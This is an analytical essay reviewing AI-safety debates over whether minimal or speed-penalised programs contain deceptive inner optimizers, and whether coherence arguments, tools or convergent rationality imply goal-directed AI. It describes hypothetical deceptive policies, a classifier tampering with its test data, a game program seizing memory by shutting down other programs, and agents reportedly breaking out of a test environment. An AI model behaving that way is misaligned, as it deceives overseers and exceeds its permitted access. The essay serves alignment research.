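In her follow-up, Taylor concluded that maximally efficient agents would probably have daemons. She also argued that effective defences must be compatible with efficiency. Daemons that take over an AI system have to run it, and they face the same danger from their own subagents. Unless daemons keep replacing daemons forever, some agent in the series must be able to defend itself. If that agent can do so while remaining efficient, its predecessors presumably could have too.

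The security overhead might grow quickly with an agent's size. Taylor imagined the world spending 10% more on security against nations, each nation spending 10% more against cities, each city 10% more against individuals, and so on down to the parts of cells. If these increases compound, ten levels multiply the total by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A larger agent has more levels, so no fixed multiple is enough for agents of every size.

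One commenter thought the endless series of daemons was relatively plausible, since a sophisticated daemon might accept the risk of being overthrown because, on average, it gained as much by overthrowing others. But the commenter thought it quite unlikely that defence would be burdensome enough to cause an unrecoverable problem in practice.

An agent can also defend against the wrong threats. Taylor considered an agent that runs on real hardware but whose goals concern only an idealized computer. It would guard against errors that could happen in the idealized computer and ignore "row hammer" attacks, which change bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones.

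These defences are less obviously relevant to a finished circuit than to an agent that keeps creating subagents, because every gate in a minimal circuit for a fixed problem is already in place. The danger returns if the circuit itself runs a search, because the search may create a daemon each time the circuit runs.

### Reasoners that the task puts there

Some of the counterexamples in the comments show only that a task can require a reasoner. In one, the input is a string of 10¹⁰⁰ bits that describes a Turing machine, and the circuit must output the machine's first 10¹⁰⁰ configurations. Some of these machines simulate a person. When the circuit receives a description of such a machine, it has to simulate the person too, so even the smallest correct circuit will sometimes contain a consequentialist reasoner.

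This reasoner comes entirely from the task, because the circuit is a general simulator and the input specifies the person it simulates. Christiano had already said that a theorem would need to assume a "generic" problem, to rule out problems with consequentialism embedded in them, but nobody in the discussion managed to define "generic".

Another counterexample concerns a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. To predict well, the circuit may have to contain a copy of the opponent. This seems an unfair objection, because we asked for a model of an adversary, so the commenter made the opponent more cunning. The new opponent knows that the later games will be different, so during training it pretends to be another player whose strategy tempts us into a reply that is easy to exploit. The minimal circuit copies this pretence, so we win in training and lose the later games.

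Here too the reasoner comes from the task, since the opponent produced the training data. But the circuit might not need to contain it. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the opponent plays rock throughout training. The smallest predictor always predicts rock, so we learn to play paper. When the opponent switches to scissors, we lose, even though our circuit contains no reasoner. The smallest circuit would have to copy the opponent's planning only if the moves were so varied that storing them took more gates than computing them, which is the condition behind premise 3.

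A third commenter tested a possible definition, that a circuit contains a daemon if it optimizes more than the problem requires. The test case was a powerful agent whose output is replaced with something random 5% of the time. A circuit can predict this noisy agent reasonably well without memorizing the noise, so the smallest one may just copy the agent without it. That circuit would pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the noisy agent, and so would contain a daemon under this definition. The goals again came from the task, though the preference for small circuits removed the random errors.

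### Reasoners that save computation

Wei Dai's objection was more serious for Christiano because it showed how selecting for small size could itself produce a daemon. Dai had already attributed people's simpler goals to evolution's lack of computing power. He asked what would happen if we searched for the smallest circuit that did as well as humans at leaving descendants in some range of environments.

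A circuit could start each decision from the goal of having descendants and work out that this requires staying alive, which requires food, which requires a hunt. If the first steps nearly always lead to the conclusion that it needs food, a smaller circuit can start with the goal of getting food and plan only the hunt. It would still reason about consequences, but in a new environment it would keep pursuing food even when food no longer led to descendants, which makes it a daemon.

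This is the same edit as writing in "yes". Christiano's version removes the reasoning that connects a daemon's own goal to good predictions, leaving a circuit that just predicts. Dai's removes the reasoning that connects the intended goal to food, leaving a circuit that wants food for its own sake. In Dai's case the task requires some planning, but the preference for small circuits selects the wrong goal. Christiano accepted the point and said his arguments could only plausibly apply to downstream daemons, which produce the selected result as a means to something else. He thought the arguments were most useful for making prediction safe.

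Another commenter doubted that replacing the goal would save much. Humans have a great deal of general machinery rather than separate parts for pursuing reproduction and for watching for a chance to rebel, and their goals take up almost none of it. A better-designed mind might be much smaller than a human one and still be just as much of a daemon. The commenter also saw no reason why pursuing a substitute goal should work better than pursuing the intended one, and suspected that evolution used substitutes only because it couldn't easily reach anything better. Dai's reason is that substitutes save computation at run time, and the saving may be considerable even if writing down the goal takes only a few gates.

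Minimal circuits might also contain general-purpose parts for reasons unrelated to goals. One reader described a task that can require up to n solutions of problem A and up to m of problem B, but never both maximums at once. Suppose each maximum is 10, the total never exceeds 12, and a part that solves only one of the problems takes 1,000 gates. Separate parts for all cases take 20,000 gates. If a part that can solve both problems takes 1,500 gates, 12 of them take only 18,000, plus the gates needed to direct each problem to a free part. A circuit needs gates for every step it might take, but general-purpose parts can still make it smaller when the task varies enough.

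### Demski's speed prior

Demski's *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) took up a harder case. The speed prior modifies the universal prior by adding a penalty for running time. If a program has a length of L bits and runs for t steps, its weight is proportional to

2^(−L) / t = 2^(−(L + log₂ t)).

Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program. This is much milder than the penalty for circuits, because a circuit that does twice the work needs about twice as many gates.

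Demski began with what looks like the worst case for safety, in which intelligence is only search. He assumed that an agent can find a solution only by brute force or by using built-in knowledge that narrows the search. Each bit of knowledge halves the number of possibilities, so k bits reduce the search time by a factor of 2ᵏ.

Suppose a problem's answer is 40 bits long. A program that stores the answer is penalized 40 bits for length. A program that tries all 2⁴⁰ possibilities is penalized 40 bits for time, plus the length of its search procedure. If the searcher has 15 bits of built-in knowledge, it is penalized 15 bits for length and 25 for time, which again totals 40. Searching therefore never beats storing the answer, and a daemon that searches can have at most the same weight as a program that just gives the answer. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so under it a short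 brute-force program easily outweighs one that stores the 40-bit answer.

Demski called the argument "very fake" and hoped only that it might inspire real mathematics. He wrote that even if the argument works, "at most equally likely" is a rather sad conclusion.

The balance also depends on there being only one answer. Suppose a program must give 100 unrelated 40-bit answers, each of which it can check separately. Storing them takes 4,000 bits. Searching for them one after another takes 100 × 2⁴⁰ steps, which adds a penalty of only about 47 bits, plus the length of the search procedure. Because the speed prior penalises extra time so lightly, varied tasks can favour a searcher by a very large margin.

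Most of the objections were to the assumption about search. One reader gave the example of a system of linear equations whose unknowns are all 0 or 1. Brute force takes time exponential in the number of unknowns, but with Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, the number of steps is roughly the cube of the number of unknowns. For 1,000 unknowns, this is about a billion steps, or a penalty of 30 bits, while the answer can be 1,000 bits long. The method's description stays the same length however many equations there are. The reader thought that Demski's assumption was more plausible for problems with no known fast method, but that it was probably a bad model of intelligence. If it were a good one, any intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and building one would probably take a very long time.

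Demski had suggested that humans can search cleverly because evolution has stored a large amount of compressed advice in their genes. A commenter tried to refute this by putting the human genome at about 4 billion bits and humanity's total running time at about 10³⁶ neuron firings, which adds only 120 bits. Yet people have produced more than 10 gigabytes, or 80 billion bits, of text and other data that random choice would almost never produce. Someone replied that a short program can also produce a long, improbable output. A 20-gigabyte book containing only the letter "a" is extremely improbable as a random string, but it takes very little advice to write. The genes might likewise describe a compact learning algorithm that finds the rest. This reply answers the calculation, but it also weakens Demski's argument, because a small amount of advice can then save far more search than his exchange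 rate between the two allows.

Demski also had doubts, because a sufficiently complicated setting might force a large neural network to learn a general consequentialist reasoner if a compressed list of good responses wasn't enough. He concluded that the worst case may be that some kinds of intelligence don't look like search and nobody knows all of them. A daemon could then be smarter than the search that found it, and the search would favour daemons because they solve problems more efficiently.

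### Circuits that learn

Hubinger answered no to Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), based on research he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. He wanted to know whether developers could make a learning algorithm much more likely to produce aligned models by changing which kinds of model it favours. If small circuits were always free of daemons, favouring them would be an obvious change to try.

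His result depends on two assumptions. The first is that for some set of natural tasks, the fastest solution is to run some form of machine learning that finds a good policy. The second is that for at least one task, this learning produces deceptive behaviour. If both hold, there is a natural task whose minimal circuit also produces deceptive behaviour.

Suppose a circuit has to play 1,000 different games to a given average standard, with the input naming the game. Storing a separate policy for each game takes 1,000 gates per game, or a million in all. A circuit that learns a policy for whichever game it receives takes 200,000 gates, and no smaller circuit meets the standard. In one of the games, the policy it learns is deceptive. Storing an honest policy for that game would fix this but add gates, so the smallest circuit keeps the deceptive policy as long as that policy scores well enough.

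Hubinger's proof uses Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe a task by its states, the available actions, the chances that each action leads to each state, and the rewards. A commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means, so it would work for any other property of a policy, including a harmless one. The proof needs only a circuit that is as small as possible while meeting an average standard across all the tasks, and that has the property on at least one of them. The circuit doesn't have to perform a search.

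The result is therefore solid but depends heavily on its assumptions. It shows that a preference for small circuits doesn't automatically remove a daemon that learning has produced. It assumes, without showing, that learning is sometimes the smallest method and that learning produces daemons, which is close to what the convergence claim was supposed to establish. A later critic accepted the reasoning but rejected the first assumption, arguing that search isn't the most efficient way to perform modern tasks on modern networks. The critic also thought that Hubinger defined "search" more broadly, so part of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

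A minimal circuit might do its own learning and so create deceptive optimizers. Christiano called this argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer", but he thought it left open whether the search for minimal circuits could itself be responsible for such optimizers or would always be an "innocent bystander".

In the games example, the preference for few gates selects the learner, and the learner's internal training then selects the deceptive policy. If that training had also searched for the smallest policy, it might have found an honest one. Christiano saw some hope in this, because if penalizing computation prevents deception without making a system uncompetitive, developers could try to train the system so that any learning inside it uses the same penalty.

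### Small circuits and trained networks

Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simple programs. His example was weight sharing, in which a neural network uses the same adjustable numbers in many places. An image network can store one edge detector and apply it to every part of a picture. This keeps the description short but saves no computation, whereas a circuit would need a separate copy of the detector for each part. He studied minimal circuits because people have unusually strong intuitions about them and because he expected the ideas to help with more important problems.

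Ordinary training doesn't select for speed either. The critic of Hubinger's assumption pointed out that a network's size and running time are usually fixed before training begins. Gradient descent then tends to favour networks with a low L2 norm, meaning that the sum of the squares of their adjustable numbers is small. The critic suspected that an argument like Hubinger's would work for this preference too.

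Developers could still add a penalty for time. Later work under Hubinger's mentorship explored whether this would select against deceptive models, since a deceptive model needs time to work out whether it is still in training. Hubinger's result means developers couldn't rely on the penalty alone. The penalty might also favour a mixture of storage and planning over either one. For board games, an efficient program might store the solutions to the most common endgames and calculate the rest when needed, using the stored solutions to save time. A system that had to learn many board games might learn this template and adapt it to each game.

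A related question is whether the most efficient program for acting in the world would keep its model of the world separate from its planning. A commenter on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* thought it would be very interesting to prove that it must. Without such a proof, the most efficient planner might mix the two so thoroughly that nobody could tell which part forecasts and which part chooses.

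## Whether strong performance implies pursuing goals

A chess program that looks ahead satisfies the convergence claim, although it reasons only about chess. MIRI's worry also needs premise 5, that a reasoner found by search pursues outcomes generally. One could argue for this premise from performance alone. If sufficiently capable behaviour always had to be goal-directed, the premise would hold almost regardless of which program the search returned.

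### Predicting that a player will win

An observer can be more confident that a much stronger chess player, such as Deep Blue, will win than that it will make any particular move. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty.

The reader who imagined two superhuman chess programs, one playing like Tal and the other like Petrosian, asked whether they would contradict Arbital's claim that no habit takes priority over winning. They need not, because chess has only three results, and a position often has several moves that are equally certain to win. If there were four such moves, one of them a spectacular sacrifice, the Tal-like program could choose the sacrifice and the Petrosian-like one the quietest move, and "it will win" would still be the best prediction about either. The prediction would fail only if a program sacrificed a piece when doing so gave up the win. The reader also wondered whether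 styles would fade as programs got stronger. They might never disappear, because such ties are so common.

Predicting the result also doesn't tell us how far ahead or how broadly a program forecasts. In a discussion of coherence arguments, one commenter observed that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without anyone seeing one shut down other programs on its computer to free up resources for itself. Another reader described how a program like AlphaZero could learn to do that. Looking ahead uses a lot of memory, and a computer that runs out may shut down another program. If searching very widely early in the game triggers this, the chess program has more memory for the rest of the game and plays better, so training strengthens its tendency to search widely early on.

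The chess program in this story never represents the other programs or their memory. It looks ahead when choosing chess moves, but outside the game it repeats actions that worked before. So even a system that seizes resources might not be planning beyond its task.

### A circular trip

The coherence argument tries to infer that competent agents have goals from the claim that agents with incoherent preferences waste resources. For example, an agent with circular preferences might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending where it started with $150 less. Decision theorists call such a loop a money pump.

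No set of values for the three cities fits this behaviour. San Jose would have to be worth at least $50 more than San Francisco, Berkeley at least $50 more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least $50 more than Berkeley. Together, these differences would make San Francisco worth at least $150 more than itself.

The agent's preferences violate transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Transitivity is one of four conditions in a standard theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the theorem in the context of AI. Of the other three conditions, completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B still does so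 when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximized expected utility. For an action a, this is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world, Cr(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* applies this to advanced AI, arguing that strong and general optimization should remove behaviour that is plainly worse than some easily computed alternative. For example, the agent or its programmers might notice that it keeps paying for circular taxi rides and fix the problem. We therefore shouldn't expect to predict any particular incoherence in a highly optimized agent, though it could still make mistakes too subtle for us to find.

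### Shah's reply

In December 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He accepted that a superintelligent agent would look to us as if it maximized expected utility, but argued that we cannot infer from this whether it has goals, because every possible agent maximizes some utility function.

To construct one, take any policy, and let h be the history of everything that has happened so far. Then define

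U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no policy can score higher. The circular traveller also counts as maximizing utility if we give it a utility function that rewards each leg of the trip, because it is then paying $150 for travel it values.

The construction needs a small change if a policy can end its own run. Suppose a robot has ten steps, and its policy is to drive off a cliff at the third. Following the policy earns one point for each step, for a total of 3. If the robot brakes at the third step instead, it earns nothing for that step but can earn a point on each of the remaining seven, for a total of 9. A commenter proposed awarding 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy, so that braking earns only 2. Shah had assumed that the run never ends, in which case either version works.

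Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximize a utility function of this kind, and there is no particular way to exploit them, but neither seems to be pursuing a goal. He thought such an agent could in principle be intelligent, because it might contain an accurate model of the world that had no influence on its actions.

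One reader suggested that the twitching robot could still be dangerous, because a broken robot can't twitch, so it might gather resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that this would be true of a superintelligent agent that tried to maximize its twitching. But his robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks, we can say that it was maximizing a utility function that rewarded breaking at that moment. The utility function is our description of the robot and doesn't cause it to move.

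Shah also described the theorem as a way to compress a description of an agent's choices. With 10 possible outcomes there are 45 pairs, so a full list of the agent's choices between them has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 10 outcomes is enough. Adding gambles makes the number of possible choices infinite, but if the agent meets the theorem's conditions, 10 utilities are enough to describe them all. The theorem doesn't limit what those utilities can be. Shah then asked readers to imagine an AI in a world without chance that could predict everything exactly. Most of the conditions would be irrelevant, leaving little more than transitivity, yet the AI would presumably be just as dangerous, so the danger must come from something other than the theorem's conditions.

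He agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot. But that is a fact about developers, and he objected only to inferring goals from intelligence without such facts. He also expected an agent with an explicit utility function inside it to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that somebody can write down must be fairly simple.

This last point helps the convergence claim. If the first four premises are true, the search has produced a consequentialist reasoner, which ranks outcomes internally. The coherence argument couldn't establish that such an internal ranking exists. However, the ranking may cover only chess positions.

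### What optimization would remove

A later critic objected in the comments that Shah's construction shows what is possible, while the original argument was about what strong optimization would produce. The critic argued that almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will penalize a strategy that goes in circles, and that evolution does the same to animals. A preference for histories full of circular trades is logically possible, but training would remove it. The critic cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents, and said that agents with arbitrary circular preferences would have been too incoherent to get out of their test environment.

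Another commenter replied that the argument makes two claims, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first claim, but that reason doesn't follow from any theorem. The commenter still expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but acknowledged that nobody had a proof. The two disagreed less about AI than about how much the argument depended on the theorem.

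The appeal to training also has a limit that matters for premise 5. Training that penalizes taxi rides will remove circular taxi rides, but it gives no direct reason to expect sensible preferences about goods that never appeared in training, unless the program learned a general way of avoiding waste. The coherence argument was supposed to establish whether it would.

In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (last edited in December 2015), Yudkowsky and alexei give two reasons to expect that an important AI will have undergone strong and general optimization, either of which would be enough. The practical ways to produce a powerful agent tend to involve such optimization, and a powerful agent would probably apply it to itself. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75%. The exception he had in mind was a system made by running known algorithms with large amounts of computing power,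 with something preventing it from modifying itself or creating other agents.

When a commenter brought up the 75%, Shah answered that on his reading he would have said more than 95%, because nobody finds a powerful agent by chance. But the exception puzzled him, because known algorithms such as Dijkstra's, a standard method for finding shortest paths, already seemed highly optimized to him. He would have counted this case in favour of the claim, whereas Yudkowsky counted it against, so he concluded that he didn't know what "optimized" meant.

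The word "general" may account for some of the difference. Dijkstra's algorithm is very well optimized for finding short routes, but nobody selected it for anything else. A program can undergo enormous pressure to do one task well and still have no preferences outside that task. The 75% estimate also covers only whether the pressure occurs. Someone who accepted that estimate and thought such pressure had an 80% chance of leading to general goals would put the probability of both at 60%.

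Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued for the weaker conclusion that coherence may make goal-directed behaviour more likely even if it rules out no behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are goal-directed. If half of the others become goal-directed after noticing their own waste, the number rises to 60. This is consistent with Shah's construction, which shows that the remaining 40 break no coherence rule. Evidence is needed to determine how strong this force is and whether it acts on systems that never examine their own preferences.

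Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, also accepted Shah's argument as technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. A commenter on Shah's post suggested that limits on an agent's size might provide the connection. An agent with a separate random action for every history would need an impossibly large table, which was also Ginsberg's objection to universal plans. Any agent we can build must therefore have some compact structure. Shah pointed out that the twitching robot also has a compact structure. Limits on size rule out the giant table but still allow many small programs without goals, including the two-line rule for the open grid.

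### Moments and histories

Shah's construction assigns utility to whole histories, so a natural response is to require that utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. Richard Ngo examined that response in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He noted that the theorem concerns an agent's preferences between mutually exclusive outcomes at one time. Extending it to behaviour observed over time requires a new definition of coherence.

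If the outcomes are entire histories of the universe, no behaviour is incoherent. If they are momentary states, the circular traveller looks incoherent again, because it paid to return to a state it had left. But this definition also excludes some reasonable goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. No momentary state settles whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

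The traveller can also escape the charge of inconsistency, because it never returns to exactly the same state. It is older, may be sunburned, and remembers the journey. People ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call them inconsistent, even though the second time they get the ice cream along with a memory of having refused it. No coherence condition requires an AI to ignore these details.

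Ngo also noted that the theorem doesn't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He was willing to set this gap aside for very intelligent systems, because the better an agent is at achieving its goals, the more it stands to lose if they change. He concluded that an openly informal notion of goal-directedness should replace formal coherence. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the overall argument.

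The sunburn objection is logically correct but weak as a forecast, because a search has no obvious reason to produce an agent that cares about such details. The example of the author's book is a more serious problem for the coherence argument. It is much less of a problem for premise 5, because a consequentialist reasoner can have preferences about histories. The author, for example, can plan for a thousand years of readers by forecasting what will keep the book in print.

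### How much coherence is worth having

Bales divides the coherence argument into three claims and rejects all of them. One claim is that a money pump supports each of the theorem's four conditions, but no one has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that dreads some outcome so much that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, another to avoid a 1% risk, and another to avoid a 0.01% risk. The agent has no guaranteed loss because each penny buys a lower risk, though paying may look foolish.

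Another claim is that an advanced AI will avoid exploitation, but Bales thinks complete immunity would probably not be worth the effort. To run a money pump, somebody has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. That person could often just lie to the agent instead, and even a perfectly coherent agent can fall for a lie. The effort of removing every inconsistency could also go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. Exactly maximizing expected utility also becomes computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in enough detail.

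Self-improvement might not fix the problem either. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. It could make the successor coherent by having it prefer A to C. But then the successor would pay to exchange C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

Successful institutions often have incoherent preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A board of these three will vote two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X. Many companies nevertheless let their boards decide by majority vote, in markets where bad decisions hurt them. Bales treats this as suggestive rather than decisive. He also cites findings that many non-human animals come closer to satisfying the coherence conditions than people do, possibly because people's more detailed view of the world leaves more room for inconsistency.

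The third claim is that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility would help us predict its behavior. Bales rejects this for much the same reason as Shah, which is that the information is useful only if we also know something about the utility function.

The argument still supports a push towards approximate coherence, strongest in situations that an AI often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems about right, and it makes the important question for premise 5 how broad a range of outcomes the utility function covers. Bales gives the example of a function that awards one point for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. A system with this function has reasons to stay in operation and gather resources. A system that values only its current game may have no reason to do either, though it can be just as coherent and play just as well.

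### Tools and services

Some writers argued that developers could get the benefits of advanced AI without building anything that pursues broad goals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. A tool works out which action would best achieve some result and shows it to the user, while an agent also carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a good route and lets the driver decide whether to take it.

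Google Maps compares routes by how long they should take, so it is a planner as the term is used here. Google Maps is therefore consistent with the literal convergence claim, but it shows that a system can plan well without acting on its plans or having preferences about anything beyond them.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a broader alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (January 2019). He proposed that a large collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task, could reach very high levels of ability. For example, one service might design a chip, another test the design, and a third write the manual. Such services could also do the work of improving AI. Ngo observes that a limit on the time and resources a service uses constrains what happens over a period, so preferences about momentary states can't express it.

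The doubts raised on Arbital about leaving out consequentialism also apply here, for reasons unrelated to search. Many proposals for using an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, involve asking it for plans that people then carry out. An AI that imitates a person must also represent that person's planning internally.

The point about oracles shows that an oracle would still plan, but it doesn't establish that the oracle would care about the result. Shah made this distinction in the comments on his post, using Google Maps as an example. The person he was debating answered that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would have to build its own. They also thought it made little difference who carried out the plan, because people following a plan they don't understand are effectively an extension of the AI, and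 people who do understand it might as well let the AI carry it out. This is a fair point about the effects of a bad plan, but it leaves open whether the system that produced the plan would resist being switched off.

Imitation provides better support for premise 5. People plan across many domains, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person has to plan across them too. A program that only imitates short customer-service replies may need to plan very little.

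In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen expected agents to outcompete tools, even if tools are possible. Tools are slower because they wait for a person to approve each action. If a system chooses an action in a tenth of a second and approval takes 30 seconds, a tool needs about 300 times as long per action as an agent. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, since they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth doing.

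This adds a further search, competition between developers, which selects among whole AI systems. Such competition is a good reason to expect systems that act without approval. But a trading program can act thousands of times a second using only price data, and a service can choose its own experiments within a fixed budget. Competition favours broad goals only where the profitable task is itself broad, such as running a company, and where a group of bounded services can't do it as cheaply. Drexler and Gwern mainly disagree about how common such tasks are and how much dividing the work between services would add to the cost.

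### Convergent rationality

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thought that many of these disputes rested on a rarely stated assumption. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), he named it the convergent rationality thesis. It holds that, with enough capacity and optimization pressure, an AI will become more consequentialist even if its original design wasn't consequentialist. He had the impression that MIRI strongly believed this but hadn't explained why very clearly, while machine-learning researchers often dismissed it as a confusion.

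Krueger's example is a program that learns to classify data. Even the best classifier will make some errors because some cases are ambiguous. If somebody replaced the test data with examples from a single class, the program could score 100%. A consequentialist that valued accuracy would therefore tamper with the test data if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary classifiers don't do this even when they have the opportunity. If a strong version of the thesis is true, they would start tampering given enough capacity and pressure.

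He suspected that this strong version was wrong. An imperfectly rational agent may try to become more rational, but there may be levels it can't reach from where it starts, just as repeatedly adding 1 to a finite number never produces an infinite one. A commenter supported the thesis with the example of an agent that is rational except that its makers have fixed its belief that 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to fix that belief again, because it expects any intelligent agent to work out that 51 is prime. The successor can then discover that 51 is 3 × 17. However, the original agent already chooses its designs by their expected results, so the example doesn't explain how a system that lacks such reasoning would acquire it.

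Another commenter compared the possible systems to points on a landscape. If the thesis is true, the landscape slopes down toward consequentialism, and systems that change will tend to move that way. The commenter thought the landscape was flat, with dangerous patches that a changing system might enter by chance. Systems that change could become dangerous in either case, but consequentialism would be the expected result only if the landscape slopes toward it.

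Krueger was more sympathetic to the argument from search, and thought it broadly correct that the simplest solution to a complex enough task may be to create an agent-like process and have it solve the task. His main reason for doubt was that rationality seemed to be a design choice, since developers can make a system short-sighted or give it a flawed model of its environment. But such restrictions may not always hold. Krueger and a commenter both remembered a simulated robot that had its memory wiped at intervals and learned to store information in the position of its arms, though neither could easily find the source.

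One reader thought that even a 1% chance of the thesis being true would have most of the same practical consequences as certainty, so anyone whose safety plan depended on its being false should have strong evidence. The reader added that people could always use a harmless but powerful system to build a more agent-like one. Krueger largely agreed, but he didn't want researchers to work only on plans that promised near-certain safety, since making risky methods somewhat safer might reduce the danger faster. He called for research into the conditions under which the thesis holds. An experiment based on his classifier could give a system a way to raise its score by changing its own test data, then test whether the system starts doing so as its capacity and training increase.

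## How strong and how general a search must be

An ordinary programming language easily satisfies premise 1, that the space of candidates contains consequentialist reasoners. Premise 2, that the search can reach them, is harder to satisfy because some searches would take longer than the age of the universe.

### The limit on blind selection

Keeping the best of a million random programs gives about 20 bits of selection. The planner in the walled grid was 4,000 bits long. If only one string of that length worked, a blind search would need about 10¹²⁰⁴ draws to find it. Many different strings can do the same job, so the search would need fewer draws than that. But even if only 200 of the bits had to have particular values, it would need about 10⁶⁰.

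Suppose that those 200 bits come in 20 pieces of 10 bits, and that each correct piece raises the score whether or not the others are in place. The search can keep each piece as it finds it. A piece takes about 1,000 tries (2¹⁰), so all 20 take about 20,000. If five of the pieces instead raise the score only when all five are present, the search has to find their 50 bits at once, which takes about 10¹⁵ tries. The total therefore depends mostly on the largest number of bits that the search must find at once before the score improves.

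Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Optimization*, in reply to the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He accepts that shaking wouldn't, but natural selection keeps the chance mutations that help, and over a few billion years their accumulation has produced rabbits.

A planner can develop gradually if a little foresight is useful. In a puzzle where a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, a program that forecasts one push ahead will avoid some mistakes, and one that forecasts two will avoid more. The first step may be the difficult one, since a forecast doesn't help until some part of the program uses it to choose a move.

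Gradient descent doesn't draw candidates at random, so the arithmetic above doesn't apply to it. But it also depends on partial success, because it can't make progress where no small change improves the score.

### What evolution found

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced people, who plan. This shows that a search without foresight can produce a consequentialist reasoner. It is much less clear how often this happens, and Yudkowsky's own essays from 2007 give reasons to think that evolution usually finds something simpler.

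*Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* observes that a simple beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population. A nut tree doesn't last long enough for squirrels to evolve knowledge of where it stands, so they need brains that can learn. Evolution arrived at reinforcement learning "over and over." An animal needs a sensor that detects calories and a mechanism that makes it eat more of whatever tastes like the food that triggered the sensor. It doesn't need a model of digestion, just as a bird doesn't need a model of the airflow over its wings. One commenter suggested that this machinery is also easy to reuse, since evolution can attach new inputs to it.

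Yudkowsky contrasts this with an experiment on chimpanzees. Food sits in a locked transparent box. The key to that box is in another transparent box, the key to that one is in a third, and so on through five boxes. Five more boxes form a series that leads to nothing. The chimpanzee has to choose between two keys, one for each series. It can find the right one by working backward from the food, and Yudkowsky cites a 1970 study by Dohl in which chimpanzees learned to do this. (A chimpanzee that always faced the same boxes could just remember which key had paid off, so the task tests planning only if the experimenters keep changing the arrangement.)

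In the next day's essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote that "it's hard to build a powerful enough consequentialist". Reinforcement learning had existed for millions of years before human ancestors began to plan across domains. He thought planning was a fairly simple addition, because brains could use it to get the food and sex they already wanted. If so, evolution only had to add forecasting to rewards that already ranked outcomes, rather than make one large jump.

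His remark seems to conflict with the convergence claim, but the two are compatible if it takes very strong optimization to produce a planner. Searches could almost always produce one eventually, but rarely run for long enough.

Only one of the millions of species alive today reasons across many domains at a human level. This doesn't mean that evolution's success rate at producing such reasoners is one in millions, because species share ancestors and so aren't separate runs of the search, and many reproduce well without planning. But the existence of humans doesn't show that the rate is high either. Only a species that can reason can ask how often reasoners evolve, so any species that asks will find that reasoners evolved on its own planet. Given enough planets, this would be true whether reasoners evolved on nine in ten planets with life or on one in a billion.

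Planning that evolved several times independently would be better evidence for "tends to". Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he knew, no species outside the primates could solve the puzzle with the boxes. A commenter replied, without citing a study, that whales and dolphins, crows and their relatives, and octopuses could. Octopuses are molluscs, so any planning they do presumably evolved separately from that of apes. If the commenter is right, limited planning has evolved several times, although human-level planning has still evolved only once.

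Learning takes time and energy, which may explain some of the difference. Several commenters on the essay noted that selection in a stable environment should therefore favour animals that are born knowing what to do. One guessed that humans rely so little on instinct because our ancestors kept disrupting their surroundings. This is speculation, but it fits the argument that varied tasks favour a planner.

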